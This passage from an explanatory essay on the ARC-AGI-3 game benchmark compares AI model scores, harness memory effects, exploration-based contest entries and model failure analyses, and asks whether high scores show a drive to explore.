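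Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for Astra.

| Model | Score on the standard test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

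Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. This harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

OpenAI had already noticed this effect in an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the official leaderboard completed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

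Some of the poor scores therefore came from forgetting. Sorg's forgetful bird needed a bonus for exploring to make up for its poor memory, but better memory alone raised the language models' scores.

More reasoning also helped on the standard harness, although not at every setting. Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning set to "none", 17.5 at low, 38.6 at medium and 62.7 at the maximum. On the harness with better memory, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. Long deliberation before each move seems to matter much less when the model can build on what it has already worked out.

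The scoring formula leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's best run on the standard harness, at the maximum thinking setting, cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game, while people in the foundation's tests received about $13 a game before bonuses. The medium setting cost more, about $48,000, presumably because Astra wasted more moves when it thought less.

### What happened to the programs built to explore

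Programs that mainly explored did best in a preview contest in the summer of 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) ranked entries by how many levels they completed in three games that the entrants had not seen. The top four entries all explored using improved versions of random search.

| Entry | Method | Levels | Score | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the picture | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 |
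| Blind Squirrel | Maps the game and learns which moves lead onwards | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Seeks untested actions | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random search with rules | 11 | 2.24% | 39,881 |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes programs | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 |

The language-model entry Fluxonian came second by score, which takes account of wasted moves. It made about 2,400 moves for each level it completed, compared with about 14,000 for StochasticGoose. Both figures include moves made on levels the entries never finished.

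StochasticGoose used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and favoured those. It could favour an action even if that action changed the picture in the same way every time, so its preference was closer to the reward for control than to the reward for novelty. In one game it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned what it could click on.

The third-placed program, by Rudakov and colleagues, searched for untried actions much more directly. It divides the picture into patches of a single colour and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It keeps a map of every state it has reached and every action it has tried there. If its current state has untested actions of high enough rank, it takes one at random. Otherwise it follows the shortest known route to a state that does. When it can no longer reach any such actions, it moves on to lower-ranked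 ones.

Like Go-Explore, Rudakov and colleagues' program returns to places it has only partly explored. It uses no learning, no reward and no information about what winning would look like. With 4,000 moves per game, it completed 10 levels in the three hidden games. A program that moved at random completed 6, and Fluxonian, with about as many moves, completed 5. Given eight hours, Rudakov and colleagues' program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in all six preview games.

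The program completed only 12 levels in the contest because of a programming error. When an action reset the game, the program did not record that it had tried that action. If that action was the nearest one still listed as untested, the program went back and took it again, which reset the game, and it could repeat this indefinitely. How well a preference for new things works depends on how accurately the agent records what is new. Novelty bonuses that depended on a shifting representation had the same problem.

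The games in the contest also suited programs of this kind. ARC Prize concluded that some were too easy to win by random search, and it designed the later games to resist it. It accepted a level only if random play would win it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Because the designers excluded games where undirected exploration worked well, the full set is weak evidence of how often it works in general.

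By mid-2026, language models dominated the contest too. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prizes of the year to three entries, all built around small models that anyone can download. The winning entry, from Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, treats each game as a programming problem. It writes and runs code to study the screen and choose its moves. The team found that hand-designed tools made it perform worse.

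The second-placed entry still uses some exploration rules, but they now assist a language model instead of running the whole search. When exploring by clicking, the entry prioritises small, unusually coloured shapes, and it stops clicking on a kind of object that never responds. The foundation did not publish scores showing how much the rules contributed.

### Exploring without learning the right lesson

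*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 recorded games and reasoning traces, in which AI programs looked for mistakes and a person checked the findings. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but failed to work out why that mattered, so the early failures of language models were not mainly failures to investigate.

In one game, Opus 4.7 had discovered how to rotate a container by its fourth move and how to pour or dip paint by its sixth. It never combined the two actions to make the pattern the game required. More curiosity about the buttons would not have helped, because it had already worked out what they did.

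GPT-5.5 produced a wider range of ideas but seldom settled on one. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but still kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Both models wasted moves by acting on false resemblances to games in their training data.

One of Opus 4.7's failures does suggest a use for curiosity. It finished the first level of a game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Because it had won, it had no obvious reason to test this belief. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, and Opus 4.7 never recovered.

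A few more experiments on the first level might have exposed the mistake. In the foundation's example of a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the result and the fifth for 5/15. An agent that doubles its moves on the first level lowers its result by 5 percentage points. If what it learns lets it match a typical person's number of moves on the fifth level, instead of taking twice as many, it gains 25 points.

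A planner that knew the games worked this way would experiment freely at the start, while one that considered only the current level would finish it as soon as it could. The second planner might do better if it liked testing its beliefs, because the benefit of testing, like that of the first clue in the box game, comes after the period it plans for. The liking would have to be for testing beliefs in particular, since a liking for clicking on new shapes might have left Opus 4.7's theory unchanged.

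Astra did more of this kind of checking. In games where the foundation let it write and run programs, it built small models of the rules, used them to search for good plans, and kept notes. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to Soares's description of a machine that investigates surprises because explanations help it act.

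### What a high score leaves open

Skilful exploration in these games could come from a drive to explore or from a plan to win. The foundation's paper describes goal-setting as relying partly on the player's "own intrinsic drive". But at launch, models received instructions that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win. A model whose only goal is to win must first find out the rules, so it will press unfamiliar buttons just as a curious model would.

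A model may also explore little because its training already covered what it would discover. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It listed the rules before making a move when a puzzle used common ones, but scored below its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

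Astra used few moves, which is some evidence against a strong drive to explore. On the harness with better memory, it used fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that greatly enjoyed trying things would probably have used more. However, Astra could still have had a weaker drive to explore that was overridden by the goal of winning.

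Testing whether a model explores even when exploring is useless would require a different experiment. A researcher could let a model learn how to finish a level, then add an unfamiliar object, make clear that examining it could not affect the result, and see whether the model examined it anyway. The ordinary games can't test this, because an object that seems useless on one level may matter on the next, and because a level ends as soon as the player wins.

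As in the animal experiments, habit or a false belief could look like a drive, but repeating the test would help to tell them apart. An agent that falsely expects a reward should lose interest as the object keeps proving useless, whereas one that likes novelty should regain interest whenever the researcher substitutes a new object.

People are an imperfect comparison because the foundation paid its official testers for their time and gave them $5 for each game they solved, so they had a reason to explore besides interest. But more than 1,200 people played the preview games online, and many enjoyed them. The most persistent kept replaying games until they reached the fewest possible moves. Players learn little about a game's rules by replaying it after they have beaten it, so this persistence looks more like a liking for play or mastery than curiosity.

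The games also favour planning, because each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. People who solved a game typically took about eight minutes. ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Rudakov and colleagues warn that in a truly new environment, the states that interest a curious agent may have nothing to do with its task. Any drive carries that risk. A planner may instead ignore things whose use it cannot yet foresee, but there is little chance to observe this in a game that can be solved within minutes.
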